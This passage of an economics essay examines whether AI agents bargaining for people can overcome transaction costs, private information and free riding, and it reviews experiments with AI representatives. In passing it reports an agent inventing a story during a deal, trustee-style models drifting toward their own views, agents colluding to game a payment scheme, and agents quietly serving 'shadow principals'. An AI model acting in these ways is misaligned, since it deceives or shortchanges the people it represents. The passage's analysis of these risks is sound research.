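Shahidi and colleagues list learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance as transaction costs, and think agents could do all of this work very cheaply. *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2001) analyses costs that the parties must pay before they can negotiate. These can block a deal even when it would gain the parties more than they spend. Suppose a deal would gain a firm and a household £2 in total, split equally, but the firm must first spend £1.20 on studying its routes. The deal is worth making, but the firm won't spend £1.20 to gain £1. The household could offer to share the cost, but preparing that offer also costs money, so the same problem returns. If an agent can study the routes for a penny, the problem mostly disappears.

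Other obstacles to agreement remain even when communication is effortless. People can hide how much a deal is worth to them. Someone whose consent is essential can hold out for a larger share. People who will benefit whether or not they contribute can leave it to others to contribute, which economists call free riding.

Whether these obstacles contradict the Coase theorem depends on how one states it. Nearly every economist can state the theorem, but their statements differ in what they assume and claim (Medema 2020). If "no transaction costs" includes knowing what everyone wants, the obstacles do not contradict the theorem, but making search and drafting easy is not enough for it to apply.

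### One buyer and one seller

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. Suppose the object is a parking space for the evening, and its owner and a driver each value it at between £0 and £1. Every value is equally likely, and neither person's value gives any clue to the other's. Trade is worthwhile half the time, when the driver values the space more than the owner does.

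Suppose the owner and the driver each name a price, and if the driver's is higher, she gets the space at the average of the two. If both named their true values, they would make every worthwhile trade. But the owner can push the price up by asking for more, and the driver can push it down by offering less. In equilibrium, the owner asks for 25p plus two thirds of his value, and the driver offers about 8p plus two thirds of hers. An owner who values the space at 30p therefore asks for 45p, while a driver who values it at 50p offers about 42p, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 20p in total.

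Under this rule, they trade only when the driver values the space at least 25p more than the owner does, which happens about 28% of the time (9/32). The trades they miss are the least valuable ones, so they still capture about 84% of the possible gains. A fixed price of 50p, which each could only accept or refuse, would capture 75%.

Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no voluntary scheme can do better on average without outside money. Their proof covers every way of bargaining, because any procedure has an equivalent in which both sides report their values in confidence to a coordinator, who then plays their strategies for them. Anyone who would gain by lying to the coordinator would also have gained by bargaining differently in the original procedure, so they only need to examine schemes in which neither side gains by lying.

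One such scheme charges the driver the owner's value and pays the owner the driver's value. In the example, the driver pays 30p and the owner receives 50p. Neither can get a better price by lying, but someone else has to supply the 20p difference. Over many evenings this subsidy averages about 17p, which is as much as the trades gain. Any scheme that completes every worthwhile trade needs at least this large a subsidy on average.

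Faster or cleverer agents cannot avoid this result by negotiating, but better predictions could help. If everyone knows that the driver values the space at more than 60p and the owner at less than 40p, a price of 50p always works. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that fully efficient trade is also sometimes possible when people would pay more for the object if they were richer, which matters more for a house than for an evening's parking.

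Having many parties also helps. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a series of results in which trade becomes efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows. When thousands of drivers bid for thousands of similar spaces, hardly anyone can affect the price, so there is little to gain by bluffing.

With only two parties, however, it matters who starts with the right, because of private information. If the driver had owned the space, she would have kept it unless the other person valued it at least 25p more than she did. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, find the same tendency in a more general model with evenly spread values, where the most efficient mechanism always favours the status quo. The initial allocation of rights therefore affects how people use the street, as well as who pays whom.

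### A park for everyone

Unlike a parking space, a park is available either to everyone nearby or to no one. Suppose a park costs £5 per resident. Each resident values it at either £20 or nothing, with equal chance, and nobody else knows which. The average value is £10, twice the cost, so with 100 residents the park is almost certainly worth building.

Since participation is voluntary, a resident who values the park at nothing pays nothing. A resident who values it at £20 can therefore avoid paying by claiming it is worth nothing to her. She loses out only if her lie stops the park from going ahead.

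Suppose the city builds the park when more than half the residents report £20, which gives each report as much influence as possible. Among 100 residents, one report is decisive about 8% of the time. Reporting honestly is therefore worth 8% of £20, or about £1.60, to a resident who values the park at £20, and the city cannot charge her more than that on average. Only half the residents value the park, so the city can raise at most about 80p per resident.

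| Residents | Chance that one report is decisive | Most the city can raise per head | Best chance of building the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | £2.46 | 49% |
| 100 | 8% | £0.80 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | £0.08 | Practically zero |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | Less than £0.01 | Practically zero |

The last column gives the best result that any voluntary scheme can achieve while covering its costs on average. Such a scheme can build the park only when an unusually large share of residents report £20, which hardly ever happens in a big city.

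Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved a general version of this result in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*. If everyone must agree and people's values are independent, the chance that a group approves a worthwhile project falls to zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which everyone knows that the project is worthwhile. That knowledge was enough for the sale of a parking space to go through, but it isn't enough to get the park built, because the residents still have to divide the bill.

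The factory that wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents has the same difficulty. Suppose each resident is equally likely to suffer £20 of harm or none, and the factory would gain £15 per resident. The average harm is £10, so a deal is worthwhile. But a resident who would suffer no harm can claim £20, and her claim has almost no effect on whether the deal goes through. The factory would have to pay nearly everyone close to £20, more than it would gain. Krier's agents could form their coalition instantly, but they would still have to find out what its members would really accept.

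The problem can be solved in special cases. Some projects, such as a weather forecast, cost the same however many people use them. On the figures in the table, 10,000 residents could raise about £800 and a million could raise about £8,000, so a large enough group can pay for a forecast. The city could also fence the park and charge £10 for entry. The half of residents who value the park would pay, which would cover its cost of £5 per resident. Charging for entry wouldn't work for clean air, because people who don't pay can't be excluded from it.

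If neighbours tend to have similar tastes, the city could instead compare each resident's report with her neighbours' and impose large fines or rewards depending on how well they match. In theory, this can make honesty financially worthwhile at very little cost on average. But an honest resident with unusual tastes could face an enormous fine, and people who dislike risk would refuse to take part.

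### Staying out of the talks

Free riding can prevent a deal even when everyone knows what everyone else wants. In Dixit and Olson (1997), *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?*, people first decide whether to join the talks, and only those who join then bargain. The air filter at the depot costs £2,000 a day and is worth £3 a day to each of 1,000 households. If 667 households join, the filter is worth £2,001 to them, so they buy it. Each pays just under £3 and gains about 0.15p. If one left, the rest would no longer buy the filter, so each has a very small reason to stay. The other 333 households get clean air worth £3 without paying.

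This outcome is efficient, but it would collapse if joining the talks cost each household a penny. In Dixit and Olson's model, too, even very small transaction costs prevent the efficient outcome. Cheap agents could help by bringing the cost of joining below 0.15p. But every household would still rather be one of the 333, and a loyal agent would try to make it one.

The agents could sign a contract that takes effect only if all 1,000 households pay £2. If one household refused, though, the other 999 would still gain by buying the filter themselves, so their threat to abandon the purchase isn't believable. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that read one another's source code before they act, which might make such a threat believable. But then a single household that refused, whether by mistake or because it disliked filters on principle, would leave everyone with dirty air.

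Fencing a park so that its owners can exclude outsiders doesn't always solve the problem either. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) considers goods like this, assuming clear property rights and no transaction costs. Some people may still do better by letting others build the park and negotiating entry afterwards, so the outcome can be inefficient.

When Hong and Lim (2016) had people play Dixit and Olson's game, the results fell short of full efficiency but were better than the theory predicts, particularly in larger groups. This may be partly because people feel they ought to join. An agent instructed to get its household the best deal might not feel that way, so bargaining through agents could bring behaviour closer to what the theory predicts.

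### Krier's bargaining club and his fee

Krier's bargaining club is meant to prevent holding out. When a developer plans a new building, software combines the minimum payments homeowners privately say they would accept into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price. Krier argues that homeowners therefore do best to state their true minimums, because an inflated claim could prevent the deal but would not raise the claimant's payment.

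This is roughly right if the developer needs only some of the homeowners and can replace anyone who asks too much, but it is wrong if all of them must agree. Suppose three homeowners would accept £2,000, £3,000 and £10,000. The lowest common price that satisfies them all is £10,000 each, or £30,000 in total. If the developer would pay up to £50,000, the third homeowner can pretend her minimum is £15,000, and all three gain an extra £5,000 each. If he would pay only £20,000, the club turns him away even if everyone is honest, although £15,000 would have been enough to compensate all three.

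The club could instead pay each member what she claims, but then every member would have a reason to exaggerate. Or an outsider could fix the price in advance, so that no one's claim affects it. But if each homeowner has a 95% chance of finding that price acceptable, all the members of a club of 100 would accept it only 0.6% of the time.

Letting a majority decide would prevent holdouts. At a fixed price of £6,000, two of the three homeowners would vote yes, and none would gain by voting dishonestly. But the third would have to accept £4,000 less than she needs. The club succeeds here because participation is no longer voluntary once its members have joined.

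Agreement is easier when people join a scheme before they know their own preferences. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe earlier schemes by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that achieve efficient results without a subsidy, but someone who already knows her own preferences may expect to lose by joining. The owner and the driver could join such a scheme months ahead, before either knows how much they will want the space on a given evening. Each could then expect to gain about 8p an evening. The scheme would have to bind them, because on some evenings one of them would want to withdraw. A club that covered hundreds of small disputes could offer its members a similar bargain.

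Krier would also charge a regular fee, set as a percentage of the claimed price, to homeowners who keep asking for too much. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be willing to pay any amount up to £1,000 for the right to block a homeowner's view, and the homeowner must sell if the developer meets her price. In this invented example, the claims that serve three homeowners best are as follows.

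| True loss from the blocked view | Best claim with no fee | Best claim with a 50% fee |
|---|---|---|
| £200 | £600 | £350 |
| £500 | £750 | £500 |
| £800 | £900 | £650 |

The fee makes only the second homeowner honest. The first still exaggerates, and the third understates her loss and may have to sell her view for £150 less than it is worth to her. The second pays £250 even if nobody builds anything, so she would have been better off without the scheme. Like majority voting, the fee reduces holding out by making participation compulsory.

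As an alternative to the fee, Krier would reduce the voting weight of people who repeatedly make very high claims. But the software would have to distinguish residents who exaggerate from those who do care that much. Krier would also make a coalition that blocks a building reimburse the people who would have benefited from it, but those people would then have a reason to exaggerate their losses too.

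### Agents that can prove what their principals want

All these results about private information assume that nobody can check what people want. An agent that holds years of messages and purchases might be able to prove what its principal wants. Suppose every resident's agent could prove how much the park was worth to her. Residents who valued it at nothing would prove this and pay nothing. The city could assume that anyone who stayed silent valued the park at £20, and charge her £10. That would raise enough to build it. But a resident who didn't want the park would have to open her records or pay £10 for it.

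Shahidi and colleagues suggest that both sides could commit their agents in advance to asking every legally permitted question and passing on only the relevant answers. A job applicant's agent could then ask about maternity leave without implying that she plans to have a child, because every applicant's agent would ask. This hides the reason for a question, but it is less useful when the price depends on the secret itself.

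Krier proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The mother's agent could prove that a doctor had diagnosed a lung condition in her household without saying whose it was. But the terms of a deal can still reveal a secret. Suppose software checks how much the driver and the owner each value the parking space and sets the price halfway between. If the driver values the space at 50p and pays 40p, she knows that the owner values it at 30p. If a driver can prove her limit, owners may also refuse to deal with her until she does.

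Verifiable disclosure could remove much of the problem for costs and medical needs, but far less of it for preferences that people can fake. A firm could document the cost of a detour with fuel and wage records, and a hospital could certify a diagnosis. Tastes are harder to prove because an agent can prove only what its records contain. If residents who like parks are charged £10, some will stop visiting parks and tell their agents that they dislike them. The agents would then honestly prove what their records show, but the records would misstate what those residents value.

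### Misreporting to a shared AI

People can lie to a shared AI for the same reasons. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a voting rule chooses among three or more outcomes based on people's rankings of them, either one person dictates the result or someone will sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem each vote for their favourite policy on the truck, and a tie means a ban. Ana votes for the ban, Ben for the charge and Cem for free passage, so the truck is banned. Ben likes the ban least. If he votes for free passage instead, it wins two to one and he gets his second choice.

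William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a system of payments under which each person, acting alone, does best by reporting honestly. Each person pays for the loss that their report causes the others. Suppose the three residents' utilities in the earlier example are measured in pounds a day. The ban is worth £10 to Ana and £2 to Cem, the charge is worth £6 to Ana and £10 to Ben, and free passage is worth £5 to Ben and £4 to Cem.

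The AI chooses the charge because it has the highest total, £16. Without Ben, it would have chosen the ban, which is worth £12 to Ana and Cem together. The charge is worth only £6 to them, so Ben pays the £6 difference. Ana and Cem pay nothing, because the charge would have won without either of them. If Ana claimed that the ban was worth £20 to her, she would get the ban but owe £8, and her gain would fall from £6 to £2.

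But Ana and Cem could cheat together. If both claim that the ban is worth £100 to them, the ban wins even when the AI leaves out either claim, so neither has to pay. Ana then gains £10 instead of £6, and Cem gains £2 instead of nothing. Personal agents could easily arrange such schemes, so they pose a risk to a shared AI that people talk to through them. Ben's £6 also has to go to someone outside the street, since a resident who expected a share of it might have a reason to change her report.

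A shared AI does have one advantage over bargainers in that it can compel people to take part. It could ask every resident whether she wants the park at £5 a head, build it if more than a quarter say yes, and charge everyone. Nobody would gain by lying, because the charge doesn't depend on a resident's own answer. Bierbrauer and Sahm call it a well-known result that, under standard assumptions, the conflict between efficiency and honest reporting disappears as the number of people grows. In a large city, one resident's report hardly affects whether the park is built. That is why voluntary payment fails, but when payment is compulsory, it also means she has little to gain by lying.

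This vote shows how many residents want the park, but not how much they want it. If the park were worth £6 to some and £600 to others, both groups would vote yes. If the AI asked for amounts, both groups would name the largest figure they thought the AI would believe.

Compulsion also leaves some people worse off. Residents who value the park at nothing pay £5 for it, and the AI cannot simply refund them, because everyone else would claim a refund too. On the street, if the truck previously drove through free, the charge costs Cem £4 a day without compensation. Even Ben loses £1, since he had £5 before and now has £4, the £10 he gets from the charge minus the £6 he pays.

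Losses may even out over many decisions. If the city builds 100 such parks, libraries and playgrounds, and each resident's tastes vary independently from one project to the next, the average resident gains £500 and almost nobody loses overall. But a resident who never wants what the city builds pays £500 and gets nothing in return. People whose tastes are consistently in the minority therefore stand to lose the most from a system that can make them pay.

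Compelling people doesn't require a shared AI. Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency in their model. A town council that can levy taxes could build the park while personal agents bargained over parking spaces. For worldwide problems such as climate change, no existing body has that power over everyone. Governments would have to create one by agreement, and each could hold out for better terms or refuse to join and let the others pay.

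## What experiments with AI representatives have found

Personal agents and a shared AI both need an accurate account of what people want. Researchers have recently begun to test how well AI systems represent people's wishes in public policy discussions, a market for second-hand goods and several bargaining games. Most of the experiments are small or artificial, but they offer some evidence on whether agents represent people faithfully, and whether they do so equally well for everyone.

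### Speaking in person, through an agent or to a single AI

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared personal agents directly with a single AI. In the experiment, 746 people in the United States helped divide a budget between four priorities for AI policy. On privacy, for example, the money could go towards requiring consent for the use of personal data, limiting government surveillance, using less data, or paying people for their data. Everyone took part in three ways, in random order and on random topics.

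In direct discussion, the person joined a text chat with four AI agents, each playing an invented American. With a representative, an agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them in a similar chat. In both cases another AI, the policy writer, drafted a budget and revised it after each round. With a single AI, the policy writer interviewed the person, received four mock interviews with invented people, and wrote the budget without a chat.

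On a ten-point scale, people gave direct discussion an average of 7.6, their representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Representatives therefore closed about half the gap between the single AI and direct discussion, 0.8 points out of 1.5. Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches a separate questionnaire that people filled in after each process. People rated representatives and direct discussion about equally fair.

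The four other discussants in each chat were simulated, so no participant's gain was another real person's loss, and nobody had to live with the budget. The study also measured satisfaction and perceived fairness, not whether the group's decision was better. A single AI could divide the money more wisely and still leave people feeling less heard. The ratings therefore matter most to those who think representation is a matter of procedure, and they are little help in judging welfare. The single AI was Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash working from a short interview, which is not much like coherent extrapolated volition.

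People generally agreed that their agents represented them accurately and said only things they would have said themselves. But these judgements explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion, so more accurate agents might not remove that preference. Some participants felt they had no agency after the interview, and one complained that the agent had been "steamrolled". Others found it hard to keep up with the AI agents when speaking for themselves. People split evenly when asked to compare a representative with a discussion among humans, which none of them had tried in the study.

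Participants also changed their minds more after speaking for themselves, shifting 15.4% of their own preferred budget, compared with 13.9% after an agent spoke for them. The difference is small, but it fits the argument that people partly discover what they want by making choices, which they have fewer chances to do when an agent does all the talking.

### Which agents get their way

Anthis and colleagues also ran thousands of discussions without human participants to find out what gives an agent influence. In 1,000 of these, agents drafted rules for large groups of cooperating AI systems. Every discussion reached agreement at the earliest possible round. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but also in another group's policy 69% of the time. Some rules were nearly universal. For example, 916 of the 1,000 policies required human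 approval for some kinds of action.

Dividing a budget produces disagreement because more money for one priority means less for the others. In 5,947 simulated budget discussions, the researchers varied the instructions to each agent, the speaking order and the underlying model. They measured an agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched what its principal wanted. For example, if a principal wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group gave each priority 25%, the group would have moved 20% of the money away from her plan, and the similarity would be 80 points.

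Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their principals' wishes as numbers or spoke later. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents built on any of the other four models, and those built on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent used structured arguments or personal stories made no difference to its influence.

A second experiment measured the size of these effects in 6,000 discussions among agents built on five Gemini models. The figures for length and cooperation below are calculated from the reported slopes.

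| Change | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Having an agent in the discussion at all | 6.2 points |
| Writing about 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Following an instruction to cooperate very little instead of very much | 3.1 points |
| Stating the principal's wishes in figures | 2.5 points |
| Speaking fifth in each round instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Using the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 points |

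If the effects of length and stubbornness are additive, a person with a wordy, stubborn agent gains about 6.5 points over a person with a brief, agreeable one. That is about as much as the average person gained from having an agent rather than none. A polite person who tells her agent to be brief may therefore give up much of her influence without knowing it.

Agents that exaggerated their principals' figures did no better than agents that reported them accurately, and in the main experiment they did worse. This is mildly encouraging for any system that relies on honest reports, but the agents were following a simple instruction to exaggerate and did not search for the most effective lie.

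Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets as a remedy, for example letting each agent speak up to ten times, whenever it chooses. Nobody has tested this. The agents in the study already sent one message per round, so equal turns do not guarantee equal influence. A word limit would deal with message length, and rotating the order would remove the advantage of speaking last. Letting agents choose when to speak might make that advantage worse, since a clever agent would save its turns for the end.

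No speaking rule would stop stubborn agents from gaining influence, and perhaps none should stop them entirely. Anthis and colleagues point out that some people have good reason to hold more detailed and assertive views than others. A parent whose child has asthma should probably give way less than a neighbour who mildly dislikes lorries. But anyone can instruct an agent to give way less. In the study with real people, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

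### Drift towards the model's views

An agent can also misrepresent its principal without being told to. In *Stance Drift* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to argue for a given position on a proposition. In one case, it was asked to agree that people should abandon the use of AI, but it wrote that "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully". The same model then read the arguments and judged which position each one took. A view can therefore change when an agent writes a message and change again when another agent reads it. The example shows how this drift happens but doesn't measure how often it does.

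Debate may add to the problem. Anthis and colleagues cite 2024 work by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents assigned political positions moved towards the model's own leanings as they argued. If personal agents do this, they may agree quickly more because they share a model than because they have compromised.

The drift also affects some people more than others. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares two kinds of AI representative. A delegate does what her voters ask, while a trustee acts on her own judgement of what is good for them. Models acting as delegates mirrored users' preferences. When models acted as trustees and weighed users' long-term interests, their decisions tended to drift towards the model's default views on contested issues, such as eating less meat, longer prison terms for violent crime and government housing for homeless people. The gaps between users' stated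 preferences and the trustee's choices were largest for conservative and low-income users.

This is awkward for anyone who wants an AI to act on what people would want if they knew more. Some of the gap might be an improvement, since people do misjudge their long-term interests. But on a question such as prison sentences, where experts also disagree, a user has little way to tell a correction from the model's opinion. Telling the agent to act as a delegate mostly avoids the drift, but the agent then repeats the user's mistakes.

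Predicting people's views without asking them is even less accurate. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated citizens with a real panel that considered whether to resume building the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors in South Korea. Before receiving any information, 57% of the real panel wanted to resume construction. Among simulated citizens, the share ranged from 29% to 89% across six models. The models usually predicted correctly which of two groups was more supportive, but their estimates for each group were off by 10 to 32 percentage points on average.

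The simulated citizens also responded oddly to arguments. When the researchers presented a counter-argument as the agent's own earlier statement, 81% to 93% of agents changed sides. When the researchers attributed the same argument to another participant, fewer agents changed sides than when no source was given. None of the models reproduced the real panel's final result. These findings count against using today's models to simulate what the mother and the delivery firm would agree to, at least without interviewing them first. Interviews may help a good deal, since they give a model information about a particular person that it would otherwise have to guess from her age or politics.

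The obvious remedy for drift is to let people check their agents. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public platform where agents interview their users and then deliberate without them. Users can inspect what their agents say and correct them. Users could catch an agent that argues for the wrong side this way, but slow drift is harder to spot.

### A market run by agents

Prices are easier to compare than influence over policy, where nobody knows for certain what a fair share would be. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran in December 2025 among 69 employees at its San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend. Anthropic's Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the office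 messaging system without consulting anyone.

The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods. Most people were satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. However, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, while arranging for someone to spend a day with its principal's dog, told the other agent a made-up story about moving into a new home. Both errors suggest that agents can make mistakes when they fill in what a short interview left out.

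Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which deals did not count. The real market and one copy used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two copies, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Nobody knew which model they had. The differences below come from comparing the same people and items across markets.

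| Outcome | With Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | No |

The median item cost $12, so the gain from selling with Opus was more than a fifth of a typical price. One seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Anthropic warns that the price differences may overstate Opus's negotiating skill if it also found better opportunities.

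Most of the people who lost out did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, employees rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's.

That split is consistent with no preference, as Anthropic says. But with so few people, it is also consistent with about three quarters preferring Opus. The experiment therefore shows that the disadvantage was hard to notice, though some people may have noticed it. It would be harder to notice outside an experiment, because a seller who gets $38 for a bike never finds out what another agent would have got.

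Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to the chance of a sale or to the price. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews. The agents could follow instructions. One employee wanted his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout.

This contrasts with the budget discussions, where stubbornness helped and the choice among Gemini models mattered less. The setting may explain the difference, since a seller's agent that won't give way can lose the buyer, while the policy writer had to produce a budget whatever the agents said. Anthropic also notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompts and demographic characteristics affected how well their agents did.

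The participants in *Project Deal* were employees of an AI company who volunteered to trade with colleagues, using money their employer had given them. Some asked their agents to be nice. Strangers and firms would probably bargain harder, which might widen the gap between strong and weak agents, but the experiment cannot show this.

### Unequal agents and how to help the weaker side

In most other tests, better models were also better bargainers. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI buyers and sellers haggled over consumer goods. Larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and kept prices higher as sellers. The seller's model affected the result considerably more than the buyer's. That would hurt consumers if it holds in real shops, because the seller is usually a firm that can afford a good agent.

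*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found a different pattern in bargaining between firms in a supply chain. A more capable model did not necessarily win more for the buyer, and more capable models tended to produce more balanced splits. Paying for a better agent may therefore sometimes lead to a fairer deal rather than a more favourable one. A loyal agent's principal might be unhappy with that result, but a society that wanted agents to treat the weaker side decently would welcome it.

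*Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes inequalities in the availability, quality and quantity of agents. Krier's vouchers and basic computing allowance would mainly improve availability. But everybody in *Project Deal* had an agent, and those with weaker agents still did worse. A public agent would protect people only if it were nearly as good as the agents it bargained against, so the government would have to keep upgrading it as private agents improved. It would also not reduce the advantage of a party who can more easily walk away.

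*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) suggests that users could tell their agents to deal only with equally capable agents, with digital credentials certifying what each agent can do. This restriction might also discourage people from competing to have the strongest agent. It could work well for someone selling a bicycle if enough buyers have similar agents. In the mixed markets of *Project Deal*, it would have cut each person off from about half of the possible partners.

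Matching is much less useful in a dispute with a particular party. The mother on the truck's street cannot look for another delivery firm with a weaker agent, because her dispute is with the firm whose truck is outside her house. She would need either a better agent or a rule that both sides use the same one. A small claims service could supply both sides with the same agent, much as the Opus-only markets gave everyone the same model, but each side would have to trust it not to pass on their secrets.

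It may be more useful to compare unequal agents with today's online platforms than with perfectly equal agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that weaker agents are likely to lose, but points out that platforms already have great power over their users. Someone who now accepts whatever a marketplace offers could gain from even a mediocre agent. If a richer neighbour gained more, agents would make her better off but also increase inequality.

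### Bargaining games with people and agents

Bargaining games let researchers set what each item is worth to each player, whereas in a market for used goods they can only estimate it. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people played in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value of between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. If one player values blue at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, they can both gain by trading blue chips for green ones. The players took turns to propose a total of nine trades and were paid their gains in real money.

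The researchers then repeated the games with groups of language models and groups of specialised programs, which used probabilities to work out what other players were likely to accept. No group mixed people with machines. In the version with three colours, people captured 59% of the greatest possible gain and groups using OpenAI's GPT-4o captured 62%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, with 42% to 45% across the versions. The specialised programs reached 74% to 80% by making selfish offers, many of which the others rejected.

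People and GPT-4o earned similar amounts in different ways. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for, which they seemed to regard as fair. The language models often offered more, and other models readily accepted. An agent that concedes this much does well among others like it, but a tougher opponent could take advantage of it. It would also poorly represent a principal who cares about even exchanges. Both models date from 2024, and Qian and colleagues gave them little strategic guidance, so today's agents may well bargain differently.

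*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of game to study how much control people want to keep. In 81 groups of three, 243 people each played three games, with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash in each. An Advisor recommended a move, which the player could change. A Coach commented on the player's own plan. A Delegate moved for the player, who could not overrule it. On any turn, players could choose to play without help.

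When participants were asked which they would use again, 44% chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate, 15% the Coach and 21% none of them. Groups with access to the Delegate nevertheless earned the most. In an earlier study, groups of people without AI captured about 54% of the possible gain, and access to the Delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points. The Advisor and the Coach produced no clear improvement.

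The evidence for the Delegate is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The p-value, a measure of how easily chance alone could produce such a result, was 0.033. After a correction for testing three kinds of help, it rose to 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The paper also reports that players who made all their own offers earned 21.6% more in games with Delegates than people had earned without AI. That result was not statistically significant after the correction either, and it may partly reflect skilled players choosing to play for themselves.

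Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to a "human filter". People using the Advisor changed 29% of the offers it recommended, more often reducing them than increasing them. Only 30% of people using the Coach revised their offer after getting its comments. Time pressure probably played some part, since the model took about ten seconds of a one-minute turn to respond.

Whether the Delegate represented people better depends on what they wanted. The players' edits were often financial mistakes. But if a player preferred an even swap to a slightly more profitable one, changing the offer could get her what she wanted, even though it counted as a loss in the game. Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window, in which the agent acts unless its principal objects within a set time. This would suit the mother's agent, which could show her an unusual deal before accepting it. If she felt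 obliged to check every deal, however, she would gain little from having the agent bargain for her.

### The penalty for being seen as AI

A person's agent may also face people who do not want to deal with an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested this with 2,234 participants. Groups of three had to divide 12 points, worth real money, and any two players could make a deal that left out the third. Players saw each opponent labeled as human or AI, but every player was human, so any difference came from the label rather than from how AI systems bargain.

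In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned an average of £0.73 a round, about 18% less than the £0.88 earned by players labelled as human. They joined 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for the others, but this explained only 29% of the gap. The rest came from worse terms in the deals they joined, and they earned less even when all three players agreed. A law guaranteeing everyone's agent a place in the talks would therefore leave most of this disadvantage intact.

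The penalty was present from the opening offers. Some players faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI. Those who were themselves labelled human offered 3.3 points to the human-labelled opponent and 2.4 to the AI-labelled one. Those labelled AI, who did not know it, made a similar distinction. The researchers found little sign that the gap shrank over ten rounds with the same partners.

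Godazgar and colleagues found little evidence that the penalty against AI players disappears when people know that the AI represents a human. They told some groups that the AI players were autonomous and others that they acted on behalf of humans. The gap was £0.16 in the first case and £0.15 in the second, though the data do not rule out a modest difference between the two.

The gap was nearly twice as large in groups where most players were labeled human as in groups where most were labeled AI. When everyone was labeled AI, players earned £0.77, only slightly less than the £0.81 earned when everyone was labeled human. If these results from a simple online game among Americans carry over to real negotiations, the penalty would fall mainly on people whose agents bargain with humans. It could therefore hurt early users of agents but fade once nearly everyone has one. It could last longer for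 anyone who has to bargain with officials or small businesses that still negotiate in person.

### Divided loyalty

In real markets, the company that supplies an agent will often have a stake in the deal, but none of these experiments gave it one. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. Today's large online platforms are go-betweens that also profit from the deals they arrange. Kapoor and colleagues expect the companies that run these platforms to supply many of the first successful agents, because they already have users and data and have invested billions in AI.

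Suppose the company behind the mother's agent also sells advertising to the delivery firm. The agent could accept £5 for the fumes when it might have got £5.50, and *Project Deal* suggests she would probably not notice. It could do this without lying to her, by searching a little less hard for alternatives or describing the firm's offer a little more warmly.

Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call such hidden interests "shadow principals". They expect pressure from them to grow because advertisers, who now pay websites for human attention, may pay AI developers instead if agents do the browsing. Users with technical skills can adapt their agents to guard against some of this influence, so divided loyalty would worsen inequality between users even if everyone had the same product.

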